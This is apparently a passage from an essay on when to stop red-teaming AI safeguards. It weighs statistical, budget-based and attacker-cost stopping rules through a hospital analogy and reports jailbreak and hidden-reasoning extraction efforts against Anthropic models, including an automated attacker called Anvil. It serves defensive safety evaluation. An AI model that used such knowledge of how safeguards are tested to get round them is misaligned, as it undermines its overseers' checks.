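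Even a well-run final round tests only the attackers who take part. If the human experts who tried to extract hidden reasoning from Anthropic's models had stopped after 100,000 requests, just before their first substantial leak, the rule of three would have put the success rate below 3 in 100,000 requests. That estimate would have been roughly right for the experts, but it would not have applied to an attacker with a tool like Anvil, which needed 435 requests. The fresh team should therefore include the strongest automated attacker available.

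### Statistics, budget or the attacker's cost

In practice, most games stop when the money or time runs out. A budget fixed beforehand doesn't depend on the results, so the organisers can't stop at a flattering moment. They can also report honestly how much effort was spent and what it found. For example, Cunningham and colleagues state that in over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack on their production filters got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Readers can judge that effort, but they can't turn it into a probability of harm.

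An hour of testing has no fixed value, so the total number of hours is a poor guide to when to stop. 智东西 reports that two outside expert teams used more than 225 hours and 42,000 requests trying to break the cybersecurity safeguards on two of Anthropic's models, and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on everything. Anvil later completed the tasks on which the experts had failed, though this is easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

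Statistical stopping rules are most useful for accidents. Tired nurses don't study the painkiller rules for weaknesses, so next year's mistakes will probably resemble this year's, and the hospital can compare the cost of more testing with the harm it is likely to prevent. Suppose another round costs $5,000 and a typical undiscovered hazard would cost $200,000. If the round has a 10% chance of finding one, it is worth $20,000 and the hospital should play it. If the chance falls to 2%, the round is worth only $4,000, which is less than it costs. This calculation is unreliable for rare disasters, because the hospital has to guess the severity of a hazard nobody has found, and miscounting a single death can change the answer.

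For deliberate attacks, the resources an attacker needs are usually a better guide. This measure doesn't require a random sample of attackers, and it is still informative when every safeguard eventually fails. The organisers can stop once an attack takes more resources than success is worth to the attacker. The red team has to look hard for the attack that takes the fewest resources, because an attacker will use that one rather than an average one.

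A stopping rule based on the cost of an attack doesn't work for accidents, because people don't choose to have them. It also goes out of date as attackers get better tools. A hospital worried about both nurses' mistakes and thefts of painkillers would need a statistical rule for the mistakes, a cost rule for the thefts, and a budget large enough to test both.

Stopping also need not be final. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method to real traffic after release, tracking the riskiest query so far and forecasting how much longer the model can run before a failure becomes likely. The developer could then reopen the game when the forecast worsens instead of waiting for the first serious failure. A hospital has no such forecast, but it can collect reports of near misses and call the red team back when a new kind appears.
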